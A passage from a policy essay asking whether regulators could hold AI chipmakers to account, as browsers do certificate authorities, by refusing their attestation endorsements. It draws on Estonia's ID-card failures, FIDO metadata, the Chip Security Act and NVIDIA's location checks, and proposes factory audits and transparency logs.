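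Arnis Paršovs, a researcher at the University of Tartu, then discovered a second failure in Estonia, closer to the factory fraud that a chip regulator would worry about. Gemalto was supposed to generate each private key inside the card, but for some cards it had generated the keys on its own server and copied them in. Harrik reports in the Estonian outlet Novaator that security audits missed this for five years. The state itself did not audit Gemalto until the contract was ending in 2017.

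Gemalto had also put the same private key on several cards, which allowed their holders to use one another's identities. Unlike copies left on a server, such duplicates show up as matching public keys. The auditors did not detect that Gemalto was breaking the rule that keys must be generated inside the card. In a reply to Paršovs, Margus Arm of RIA said that an audit checks whether a company meets the requirements and cannot make up for faulty ones. That is a fair description of audits in general, but the rule Gemalto broke was sound.

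Estonia was not always open about such problems either. In 2012 the authorities found a flaw in the cards issued in 2011 and hid the details from the public. Arm defends repairing a fault before announcing it, but now thinks it "better to speak than to hide". Paršovs wants public incident reports like those CAs already have to write.

### What the supplier paid

Estonia's legal claims were against Gemalto. The police board sought about €300,000 because the company had not reported the Infineon flaw, according to ERR News' *PPA seeking €300,000 from Gemalto*. It also sought €152 million over keys generated outside the cards, according to ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto*. ID.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards* announced that certificates on cards affected by this second breach would become invalid and that most of the cards would be replaced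 under warranty.

Gemalto eventually had to pay €2.2 million, according to Privacy International's *ID systems analysed*. The report links the sum to the keys generated outside the cards and other manufacturing faults, not to Infineon's library. The payment was under 2% of the larger claim.

Gemalto also lost the contract for Estonia's next cards, but not because of the flaw. The police board had signed with a competitor, Oberthur, in April 2017, four months before it learned of the flaw, as ERR News' *Supreme Court rejects appeal of ID-card producer regarding public tender* shows. The French company Thales later bought Gemalto, and in 2026 Estonia began issuing cards that Thales developed under an eight-year contract. In a press release, *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe*, Thales promises remote updates to cards already in use, the feature Estonia relied on to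 deal with the flaw in 2017.

### One leaked key, many phones

Android phones use attestation to prove to an app or a bank that their keys are in secure hardware. The phone signs the proof with an attestation key installed at the factory. These keys sometimes leak, and the reasons Google (2019) gives for revoking one include accidental disclosure, mishandling and suspected extraction by an attacker. Google found the revocation methods it had borrowed from the web too inflexible and replaced them with a single public list.

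Google maintains a list of revoked and suspended keys, which anyone checking a phone's attestation can consult. Google allows four reasons for an entry: a compromised key, a compromised certificate authority, a software flaw, or replacement by something newer. The list has no entries for phone makers, so to exclude one, Google would have to act against the keys or certificates that its phones depend on.

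Revoking one key can still affect many people. Manufacturers install the same attestation key in a whole batch of phones, because a unique key would let apps track an individual phone. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* notes that when Google revokes a shared key, every honest owner's phone in the batch fails the check along with the attacker's. AI chips have individual keys, so a regulator would face this problem only if a key higher up the certificate chain leaked.

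Secure hardware in phones also still occasionally produces bad keys. *DROIDCCT* (2026) tested 505 million RSA keys from Android devices and found 94 weak ones. Some were corrupted. The researchers factored the rest and traced them to one implementation of StrongBox, Android's system for keeping keys in a separate security chip. They found no weak keys among 526 million elliptic-curve keys.

### A public record for every model

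The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, comes closer to a root program. It sets standards for authenticators, such as the small USB keys that people use to log in to websites, and publishes a database of authenticator models. When someone registers an authenticator with a website, the device reports its make and model. *FIDO Metadata Statement* (FIDO Alliance, 2025) describes how the website's server then looks up that model's entry and uses the certificates listed there to verify the device's signature.

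Each entry has a history of status reports, which can record that someone has compromised the model's attestation key, that attackers can extract users' keys remotely or with physical access, or that they can bypass the fingerprint or PIN check. According to documentation from Yubico, which makes authenticators, "revoked" means the Alliance has decided that nobody should trust the authenticator. A vendor can mark its own product "retired". A vendor that repairs a serious flaw must raise the version number in the entry, and websites must reject an updated entry that lacks the higher number.

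The Alliance reports a model's status, but each website decides how to respond. StrongKey's *metadata service mds* shows a server's settings for handling each status. A bank could reject a model whose keys attackers can extract with physical access, while a discussion forum could keep accepting it. Each report covers one model, so the manufacturer's other models are unaffected unless the Alliance or a website acts against them too.

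Authenticators send an attestation only once, at registration. To catch later problems, a website has to download the database about once a day and update its records of devices it has already accepted, as *MDS Validations during Authentication* (Duboucher, 2022) advises. A regulator could avoid this weakness by making AI chips attest repeatedly.

Intel links each server processor's certificate to its firmware version. Once Intel has issued a security update, a relying party can refuse machines whose certificates still show the old version. Owners who cannot update lose access, even though the flaw was Intel's, and Intel signs the certificates that restore access for everyone else. This method suits flaws that new firmware can fix, but it would not help if someone stole a signing key at the factory.

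### Why the owners carry most of the burden

A CA loses future sales when a browser sets a cut-off date for it. A device maker has usually been paid by the time a relying party revokes a device key, and the owner is left with a device that no longer works as intended. Estonia's cardholders had to update or replace their cards, and the experts Valtna-Dvořák interviewed expected the state, not the manufacturer, to bear the losses from a failed identity system. The supplier's penalty came years later through a contract and a court claim, a remedy that a relying party without a contract would not have had.

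There is a good argument for acting against devices before manufacturers, because a flaw in one library is weak evidence about a manufacturer's other products. Estonia repaired its cards by relying on a part of the Infineon chip that still worked, so refusing everything from Infineon would have disabled the repaired cards too. But if revocation is the only response, it treats a manufacturer that hides a flaw for six months the same as one that reports it the next day.

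Public buyers do have a harsher option, which is to find a supplier in breach of contract. One of Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees noted that such a finding by Estonia could disqualify Gemalto from public tenders across Europe, where far more money was at stake than in Estonia's own contract. Disqualification would work much like a browser's cut-off date.

Estonia also needed Gemalto during the crisis. The company helped to renew the certificates, and officials thought well of its early technical cooperation. Relations deteriorated once they came to believe the company had withheld information, and communication stalled after the state went to court.

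## Could a regulator credibly refuse a chipmaker's endorsements?

Estonia took its card supplier to court but kept using the Infineon chips, because more than half the population carried them. A regulator that checked AI chips would have a similar problem with NVIDIA. If the company expected the regulator to back down, the threat of refusal would not make it guard its factory keys more carefully or report a leak sooner.

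### What gave browsers their leverage

Browser makers could carry out their threats for six main reasons. They controlled a check that nearly every web user passed through. Site owners could choose among many CAs, and a replacement certificate cost little. Outsiders could detect much of the misconduct. Each browser maker could act quickly without anyone's permission, and none of them depended heavily on any one CA.

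A website that fails a browser's check loses visitors at once, but an AI chip that fails attestation keeps computing, so the failure matters only if a law or contract attaches a consequence to it. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman, wants such a law, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). His planned bill would require operators to have a licence to run advanced processors, and chips would be checked before they could connect. The American government could then block chips much as a browser blocks websites.

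Buyers of AI chips have few suppliers to choose from. NVIDIA received 80% or more of worldwide spending on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, according to most estimates from 2025. Its share of total computing power is smaller, because Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres and mostly rent them out. Suppose NVIDIA makes 80 of every 100 accelerators, and its rivals raise their output by half in a year, from 20 to 30. The extra 10 would replace only an eighth of NVIDIA's production. The rivals would struggle to do more, since AMD and Google, like NVIDIA, depend on TSMC of Taiwan to manufacture their chips.

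Replacing chips is also more expensive than replacing certificates. Let's Encrypt issues certificates for free, whereas a Blackwell processor would cost $30,000 to $40,000, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said when the company introduced the design in 2024. Buyers also pay for the servers, networks and cooling around it. Much AI software relies on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, and must be adapted to run well on another maker's chips.

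Outsiders found Symantec's bad certificates in public logs and worked out eMudhra's keys from public certificates, but they can't check a chip factory in the same way. Even the smuggling of whole servers has proved hard to measure. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers containing NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, complains that Huang could not or would not give numbers.

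Paying informants might help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a separate proposal, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report export violations 10 to 30 percent of the fines. If a factory certified false devices, an employee might be the only witness, and a similar reward could do more than another audit to expose the fraud.

Governments can restrict a chipmaker's sales quickly. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department told NVIDIA that new licence requirements for its A100, H100 and other processors applied at once, though the rules had originally allowed 30 days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The department had previously restricted NVIDIA's sales to China by letter, before it published any general rule. Both restrictions applied to future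 shipments, whereas refusing chips already in use would immediately hurt their owners, who would probably resist.

Governments also need advanced chips for their own work and want their countries' companies to have them. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, tells Huang that he does not care "how indispensable you or others think you are". But NVIDIA has had some success in Washington. In 2025 it lobbied, with White House backing, to strip another export measure from the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). A CA can argue with a browser maker, but it has no legislature above the browser maker to lobby.

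### When is refusal worth its cost?

A simple rule brings most of these conditions together. Refusal is credible when the harm that the relying party expects from continued trust exceeds the cost of refusing:

**p × L > N × c + D**

Here p is the probability that continued trust leads to serious harm, and L is the size of that harm. N is the number of endorsed items in use, c is the cost of replacing each one, and D is the disruption while their owners switch.

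Suppose, using invented numbers, that a CA has 100,000 certificates in use, that replacing each one costs $20 in staff time, that broken websites cost another $3 million, and that a forged certificate could do $500 million of damage. Refusing the CA's certificates would cost 100,000 × $20 + $3 million = $5 million, so it is worthwhile if p, the probability that refusal prevents such a forgery, is above 1%. A browser maker that has just learned that the CA hid a break-in could easily conclude that p is above 1%.

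Replacing 100,000 accelerators from one chipmaker at $35,000 each, the middle of Huang's range, would cost $3.5 billion. If the computing lost while their owners wait for new chips is worth another $1.5 billion (an invented figure), refusal costs $5 billion, a thousand times as much as in the web example. A regulator that feared only $500 million of damage could not justify refusal even if it were certain of the damage. If the chips instead helped to verify an agreement between states, and a hidden violation would do $50 billion of harm (also invented), the regulator could justify refusal only if it put p above 10%.

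A threshold of ten percent is hard to reach when most of the evidence is inside the chipmaker's factories. On the web, the threshold was much lower, and public evidence often raised p above it within days.

The calculation changes if the regulator can refuse the endorsement without giving up the chip. Suppose inspectors could visit the data centres, count the accelerators and seal the racks for $300 a chip, with the visits causing $70 million of disruption. Refusing the maker's signatures would then cost $100 million, and with $50 billion at stake the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Inspections would replace only part of what attestation provides, because inspectors cannot see what firmware a chip is running. But a regulator with a tolerable substitute can threaten refusal much more credibly, even against a monopolist.

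The rule also leaves out who pays for replacements. Browser makers did not buy anyone's new certificates, and a regulator would not buy new chips for private companies, so either might refuse endorsements even when the total cost exceeds the benefit. The rule doesn't count the effect on other endorsers either. Refusing one careless chipmaker would warn the rest, which could justify a refusal even if its cost exceeds its benefit in that case.

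### Refusing only new chips

A regulator could instead set a cut-off date, as Chrome has done since Symantec's staged removal, and go on accepting the chips already installed. The cost per chip would then be the extra cost of buying from another chipmaker, including slower performance and new software, rather than the full price, because the buyer would not yet have spent the money.

The table compares a cut-off for new chips with full refusal. Every input is invented except the price of $35,000. The harm at stake is assumed to be half as large for the cut-off, because it does nothing about chips already in use.

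| What the relying party refuses | N | c | D | Cost of refusal | L | Worthwhile if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of a CA's certificates | 100,000 | $20 | $3 million | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
| Its new certificates only | 100,000 | $2 | $50,000 | $250,000 | $250 million | 0.1% |
| All of a maker's accelerators | 100,000 | $35,000 | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | 10% |
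| Its new accelerators only | 100,000 | $5,000 | $500 million | $1 billion | $25 billion | 4% |

With these numbers, a cut-off lowers the threshold by 90% for certificates but by only a little more than half for accelerators, because accelerator buyers still have to accept a more expensive or slower product.

The rapid growth of data centres is one point in favour of a cut-off for chips. If a country's computing power doubled every year, the chips installed before the cut-off would provide half of it after one year and an eighth after three, even if they all stayed in use. The old chips would therefore stop mattering much before they wore out.

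But if the refused company makes most of the world's accelerators and its rivals cannot fill the gap, computing power will grow slowly and the old chips will still provide most of it. The $5,000 in the table applies only if the buyer can find another chip. If the buyer cannot, c is the value of all the work the missing chip would have done, which may be several times its price.

### Powers that browser makers lack

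A browser maker can make demands of a CA, but its only sanction is to accept fewer of the CA's certificates. A government can stop a chipmaker's exports, fine it, refuse to buy from it and inspect its offices.

Export licences are the most immediate of these powers for the United States. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because it considers those countries likely places for smugglers to divert them. The department can also attach conditions to licences. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case approval for sales of NVIDIA's H200 to China if, among other things, an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product. That test covers performance, but a similar condition could require an outside laboratory to examine how the chipmaker generates and protects its keys.

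The department already runs something resembling a root store. Its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), presumes that certain advanced chips fall under its strictest controls when a factory or packaging company wants to export them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) introduced the procedure to help factories comply. One way to avoid the presumption is to work with a chip designer or packaging company on an approved list, and companies must apply to BIS for a place on it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The list concerns who may be making chips for whom, not whose signing keys can be trusted, but the government could remove a careless designer from it, much as a browser maker removes a CA.

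Fines can also be large. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be $7 billion for 100,000 accelerators at $35,000 each. Gemalto paid €2.2 million over Estonia's cards. But the penalty applies only to breaches of export law, and a chipmaker that mishandled a factory key might not have broken that law.

Procurement bans can cover more than the government's own purchases. Since 2020, American agencies have been barred from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei, the Chinese electronics maker, even if the companies don't use it for government work. A similar ban on a chipmaker would press cloud companies that sell to the government to stop using its chips. A ban on NVIDIA would also hurt the government, since few of those companies could do without its chips.

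Compulsory inspection would do the most to make up for the lack of public evidence. Mozilla could only ask TrustCor who owned it, and Google could only ask eMudhra what had happened to its keys, but a court or a legislative committee can demand documents and testimony under oath. Scott told Huang that the committee would require NVIDIA to preserve all its records on the matter. However, much of the work on NVIDIA's chips takes place in Taiwan, where a foreign inspector would need the government's permission to enter a factory.

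These milder powers make the threat of refusal more credible. If a regulator could only refuse all of NVIDIA's chips, nobody would believe it would do so. If it can also delay a licence or impose a fine, it can punish a small failure without much disruption and save refusal for a very serious one.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon give the Commerce Department a further power through the Chip Security Act, which would make the department require a way to check whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA processors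 to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

By July, senators were preparing to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks. On 3 December, Scott announced his support, which was the last approval the Act needed from the congressional leadership. The Act had not become law by 5 December, but McGuire expected Congress to pass it and two other chip measures before the end of the year. One of those two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

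Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) contains the text offered to the House in June, which may differ from the final version. The Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on the available methods, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to put them into force. It could choose among four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the data centre;
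- periodic statements from a reliable company, usually an American one, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server;
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could also verify who owns each exported chip and where it is, keep a register, and demand the information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or shipping it. That information could include essential details of the security mechanisms. This power would help a regulator investigate a chipmaker's endorsements, though the text is aimed mainly at smuggling. Breaking the rules would violate the Export Control Reform Act and carry its fines.

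The Act has limits that matter for endorsements. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, so the department could not use it to check American data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors, although an attestation of NVIDIA's driver depends on a central processor from AMD or Intel. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch or changes to hardware. The department can waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and harm national security, and if its other powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. The drafters evidently foresaw that the United States might depend on its chipmakers too much to enforce the Act.

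Some provisions have also become weaker. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the deadline for security mechanisms has grown from 180 days in the 2025 version to a year, and that improved ones might now take four years. Rehman also criticises the inspections, which are only one option and can be announced in advance, so an operator could move chips before the inspectors came. The committee's March version, which Rehman quotes, required the department to make companies report any chip whose location they could not confirm, but under the June text the department "may" do so.

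The public would see little of the result. The June text applies the 2018 law's confidentiality rules, which restrict what officials can publish about information from companies, and its exemption from most judicial review of agency decisions. Like a CA dealing with a browser maker, a chipmaker could therefore have little ability to challenge a decision in court. But it could also lack the public argument that makes browser makers explain their decisions.

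### Objections from the industry

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says NVIDIA representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking. NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about this.

A more serious objection is that the mechanisms could give attackers a new way in, as Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues. NVIDIA made a similar case against kill switches in August 2025, calling one "a permanent flaw beyond user control", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that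 let the government listen in. Supporters of the Act reply that it requires no kill switch. Refusing a chipmaker's endorsements does not require one either. The objection still has some force against location software, which would add code that an attacker might exploit, but almost none against stock counts.

DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* warns that Chinese companies would advertise their chips as free of tracking. This would weaken American leverage in the long run, because a regulator can discipline a chipmaker only while the chipmaker has customers to lose. For now, buyers would have to accept slower accelerators to avoid being tracked, though some may do so, particularly governments that distrust the United States.

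### NVIDIA checks its own customers

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's testimony, NVIDIA announced without waiting for the Act that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It gave no date for the requirement. The software verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). It was already monitoring more than 100,000 processors, a small share of the millions NVIDIA has sold.

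According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system estimates a chip's location partly from the delay in its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it can be at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal travels both ways. An operator can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish Singapore from the data centres just across the border in Malaysia, but precise enough to distinguish either from mainland China.

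Such a check locates the key that signed the reply. If a factory had certified a false device, or someone had copied a key out of a chip, a server in Singapore could answer while the real accelerator ran in Shenzhen. Location checks therefore give the regulator another reason to worry about the chipmaker's endorsements. The government would also be depending on NVIDIA for both the software and the endorsements.

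The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation, shows how a chipmaker's supervision of its customers can fail. According to McGuire, who draws on press reports, Megaspeed became a certified NVIDIA cloud provider in November 2023, four days after changing owners, when it had no customers and almost no money. NVIDIA reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other NVIDIA customers kept supplying it. Investigators have not yet established whether NVIDIA knew that chips were reaching China. McGuire considers the case at least a massive compliance failure and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

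The announcement also shows that pressure from the home government works. Besides the location checks, NVIDIA promised a chief compliance officer and a team to test the security risks of its products and customers. Buyers respond to licences in the same way. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with customers in Malaysia, called the new licences one more hurdle but said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Companies would probably accept a requirement to pass attestation just as readily if export licences depended on it.

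### China's refusal, and other countries' options

Other governments have less leverage over NVIDIA. They can inspect data centres on their own territory, impose fines and decide what their agencies buy, but they cannot stop the company from selling elsewhere. If a country that buys 1% of NVIDIA's accelerators refuses them, NVIDIA loses 1% of its sales, or less if another buyer takes the chips, while the country loses most of its supply. A large bloc such as the European Union would have more leverage, but its members would have to agree to share the loss of supply.

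China refused some of NVIDIA's chips in 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had weakened to comply with American export limits. The agency cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and the agency published no technical evidence that they did. Over the next few weeks officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In September the agency reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip designed for the Chinese market.

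China gave up less by refusing than the example of 100,000 accelerators suggests. The United States had already barred it from buying NVIDIA's best chips, so it was giving up weakened ones. Officials also wanted companies to switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, so part of the disruption served their aims. And the agency stopped new purchases without making anyone stop using the chips they already had.

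For the same reasons, the case is a poor model for holding a chipmaker to account. eMudhra might have saved its second root with a good answer about its keys, but NVIDIA could not prove that its chips had no hidden functions. Even a convincing answer might not have helped NVIDIA if China wanted to get rid of foreign suppliers. The threat of losing a market gives a chipmaker no reason to behave better if it expects to lose that market anyway.

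Official disapproval also didn't end Chinese demand for NVIDIA's chips. In December 2026 NVIDIA was telling investors to expect no revenue from China, but according to Faisal it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. The smuggling that Huang described suggests that some Chinese buyers still wanted the more advanced chips enough to break the law.

### Weaker or stronger than the browsers?

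The argument that regulators have less leverage than browser makers rests on NVIDIA's market share. When a browser maker rejects a CA, site owners can switch to a competitor, but if a regulator rejected NVIDIA, most buyers would have to wait for another supplier's chips. A country that refused NVIDIA's endorsements would fall behind those that accepted them, and NVIDIA knows this. The regulator would seldom have strong enough evidence to justify that sacrifice, because the likely misconduct is invisible from outside. It might then renew its trust every year while the number of installed chips grew, making refusal more disruptive.

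However, a chipmaker has to sell new chips every quarter, and its home government can hold up those sales with a letter. The government can also fine the company, search its offices and make its chief executive testify, none of which Google could do to Symantec. There are also far fewer makers of advanced AI chips than CAs, and they have large headquarters and assets that a court can seize.

For the United States, the second case is stronger if the aim is to change how a company behaves. NVIDIA made its November announcements after a new licence rule and a summons to Congress, without anyone refusing its endorsements. The first case is more persuasive for chips already in data centres. Refusing all endorsements of those chips would be credible only if there were clear proof that someone had stolen a high-level signing key and inspectors had another way to vouch for the genuine chips. Most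 other countries cannot delay NVIDIA's sales abroad, so they would need either that other way to vouch for chips or a group of buyers large enough that losing their business would matter to the company.

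## What would a root program for chipmakers need?

The American government can delay a chipmaker's sales, but it first needs evidence that the company has done something wrong, and most of that evidence stays inside factories. A root program for chipmakers would have to obtain that evidence through audits, logs and incident reports. It would also need penalties less severe than refusing every chip the company makes.

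Parts of such a program already exist, mostly for other purposes. The entries in the last column of the table are extrapolations from the web's rules, not published proposals.

| Element | In use today | Proposed | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Voluntary firmware reviews; audits of SIM-card factories | – | Compulsory audits of the factories that put keys into AI chips |
| Logs | Public logs of approved software for some phones and servers | A standard that could extend such logs to hardware | A log of chip certificates, checked against production |
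| Sanctions | Separate signing certificates for products and factories | Operating licences from an international regulator | Refusing one product or factory; inspection in place of attestation |
| Ageing cryptography | American purchasing rules | – | End dates for chips' attestation keys |
| Incident reports | EU deadlines for exploited flaws | – | Deadlines for failures inside a factory |
| Joint decisions | – | Chip rules set by a group of states | A shared investigation, after which each state decides for itself |

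### Admission, one product at a time

Mozilla can reject a small CA that offers too little to Mozilla's users, but a regulator could hardly reject NVIDIA for that reason. The regulator would have the most influence just before a new product went on sale, when nobody depended on it yet. NVIDIA signs its reference values for networking devices through a certificate specific to each product, and its switch tray has its own product intermediate certificate. A regulator could therefore treat each new product as a new application and tighten its terms without affecting the chips already in use.

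A root program should require a complete list of each chipmaker's intermediate certificates and the factories that use them. NVIDIA has several intermediates for each factory, but publishes them under numbers that do not identify the factory. Chipmakers should also agree to log their endorsements, report incidents, and explain how their chips will move to newer cryptography.

### What an auditor would inspect

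At headquarters, the auditor would watch the key ceremony, in which staff generate a root or intermediate key in front of witnesses. The auditor should also test the resulting public keys, because two audits of eMudhra missed keys that anyone could have guessed in less than a second.

At the factory, the auditor would check whether each chip generates its own key, and whether an employee could get a certificate for a key generated elsewhere. Some visits should be unannounced. The auditor could also buy chips on the open market and compare their keys with the factory's records, which would expose some falsified paperwork.

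Other industries already audit this kind of work. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, inspects factories that put secret keys into SIM cards and publishes a list of the sites it has accredited. Apple says an outside observer watches it certify the keys of its Private Cloud Compute servers, which handle AI requests from its phones.

Firmware needs a different kind of audit, and the Open Compute Project's SAFE program comes closest to providing it. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) explains how NCC Group, a security firm, conducts a review. The reviewer starts with a threat model, which describes the attacks the device should withstand, and gets access to design documents, circuit diagrams and the manufacturer's engineers. Depending on the threat model, the review covers flaws within one component, the way components interact, or physical attacks.

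These reviews have found security problems. In one device, the reviewers found unclear boundaries between the main system and a new secure area, which would have let an attacker use one to get into the other. In another, they tried to skip the firmware check at startup by disturbing the main chip electrically or by similar means, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends that physical reviews also examine the chip's design code, where possible, for defences against such attacks.

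According to Dark Reading's *OCP Launches SAFE to Standardize Firmware Audits*, only some customers saw the results of earlier firmware audits. But under SAFE, the manufacturer receives a confidential full report, and the reviewer can prepare a short one for publication. Microsoft says the short reports cover where the firmware came from, whether its developers followed secure practices, and how they checked it for vulnerabilities.

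But SAFE would give a regulator too little control. The manufacturer commissions the review, and nothing becomes public unless the manufacturer asks. According to the Open Compute Project, reviewers first assess their own qualifications, and the project then recognises those that qualify. The review doesn't pass or fail devices. A reviewer can withhold the short report if the manufacturer supplied too little information, but the public might never learn that there was a review. SAFE also examines only the device and its firmware, so it doesn't cover the factory that certifies the device's key.

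A regulator could keep SAFE's methods but take charge of the reviews itself. It would choose the reviewer, receive the full report, and publish the short report whatever it contained. The chipmaker could still pay for the review, but through a fee to the regulator, so the reviewer would not depend on the chipmaker for its next contract. The regulator would have to add the factory audit separately.

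### Logging endorsements and reference values

The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general design for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), in June 2026. It extends the idea of Certificate Transparency to signed statements about any product. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) wrote *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* with software in mind but say the design also applies to hardware.

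For a chip certificate, it would work like this:

1. The factory signs a statement that contains the certificate, or only a hash of it.
2. The log's operator checks the factory's signature and applies its published rules for entries.
3. The operator adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a receipt, which proves that the entry is there.
4. The factory stores the receipt with the certificate.
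5. The regulator's verifier checks both. It can check the receipt offline, so this step also works in a data centre without an internet connection.

A chipmaker could log its reference values in the same way. SCITT lets issuers label all their statements about one product with a common identifier, which would help a regulator notice if a chipmaker had signed two different manifests for the same firmware version.

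Systems of this kind already operate for software. Google logs the factory software images of its Pixel phones. Apple logs the measurements of the software on its Private Cloud Compute servers, and an iPhone sends its request only to a server that can attest that it is running logged software. iPhones enforce the log much as Chrome enforces Certificate Transparency.

Logging must be enforced because an issuer can log some statements and leave out others. Birkholz and colleagues advise relying parties to reject any statement without a receipt from a log they trust. A regulator could apply this rule to a new product from the start. For older chips, the chipmaker would have to fill the log from factory records, and any false certificates in those records would enter the log too.

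### Who would notice a false entry?

A log proves only that the issuer made a statement, not that the statement is true. On the web, a bank can check the log for certificates issued in its name that it did not order. A false chip certificate names no existing owner who could spot it, and the dishonest company that bought it has no reason to report it.

For reference values, an independent reviewer could take the domain owner's place. SCITT allows several issuers to make statements about the same product. A regulator could reject a firmware manifest unless the log also contained a statement from a reviewer who had examined the source code and built the same firmware from it. An unreviewed version would fail the check, even with the chipmaker's valid signature.

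Somebody would have to check the number of device certificates against the number of processors. Suppose a packaging company delivers 51,000 processors to a chipmaker's factory in one quarter. The factory discards 1,200 that fail their tests and certifies the keys of the other 49,800. Of those certified processors, 300 later break. The chipmaker ships 48,500 of the remaining 49,500 and keeps 1,000 in its warehouse. A bribed employee has also certified 100 keys that belong to no processor.

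| Count | Who can confirm it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Processors delivered | The packaging company | 51,000 |
| Failed before certification | Inspectors, by counting scrap | 1,200 |
| Certificates expected | – | 49,800 |
| Certificates in the log | The regulator | 49,900 |
| Unexplained | – | 100 |

The employee could hide the difference by recording 1,100 processors as having failed before certification and 400 after. The total scrap would still be 1,500, so an inspector who counted the broken processors would find nothing wrong.

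To prevent this, the regulator could require the factory to revoke the certificate of every processor it scraps. The number of valid certificates should then equal the number of processors shipped or in stock, which is 49,500. With only the 300 genuine revocations, the log would contain 49,600 valid certificates, so the employee would have to revoke another 100 to match. Revoking the false certificates would make them useless, and revoking genuine ones would leave customers with processors that failed their checks.

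The employee might instead overstate the stock or the shipments, but inspectors can count the stock and compare the shipments with buyers' invoices and customs records. Small frauds could still go unnoticed among honest mistakes. If the factory's counts were off by 0.5%, or about 250 processors, an excess of 100 would not stand out.

Matching individual serial numbers is more reliable. If a buyer registered 100 false keys in place of 100 processors it wanted to hide, the regulator would find 100 registered certificates with no matching shipment and 100 shipped processors that nobody had registered. Matching would still fail if the packaging company took part in the fraud. It would also miss processors that a factory made without recording them and never certified, which could compute without ever responding to a check.

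### What the log would give away

A public log of chip certificates would show competitors how many processors each factory made, perhaps weeks before the chipmaker reported its sales to investors. The entries could also reveal when a new product went into production.

Logging only hashes would hide much of this. A hash of the whole certificate is safe to publish because the certificate contains a public key that outsiders cannot guess. A hash of just the serial number would be less safe, since anyone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Outsiders could still count the entries, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that comparing a log with related databases could reveal the order in which products were built, signed and uploaded. The chipmaker could submit certificates in monthly batches or add dummy entries, as long as it told the regulator which ones were dummies.

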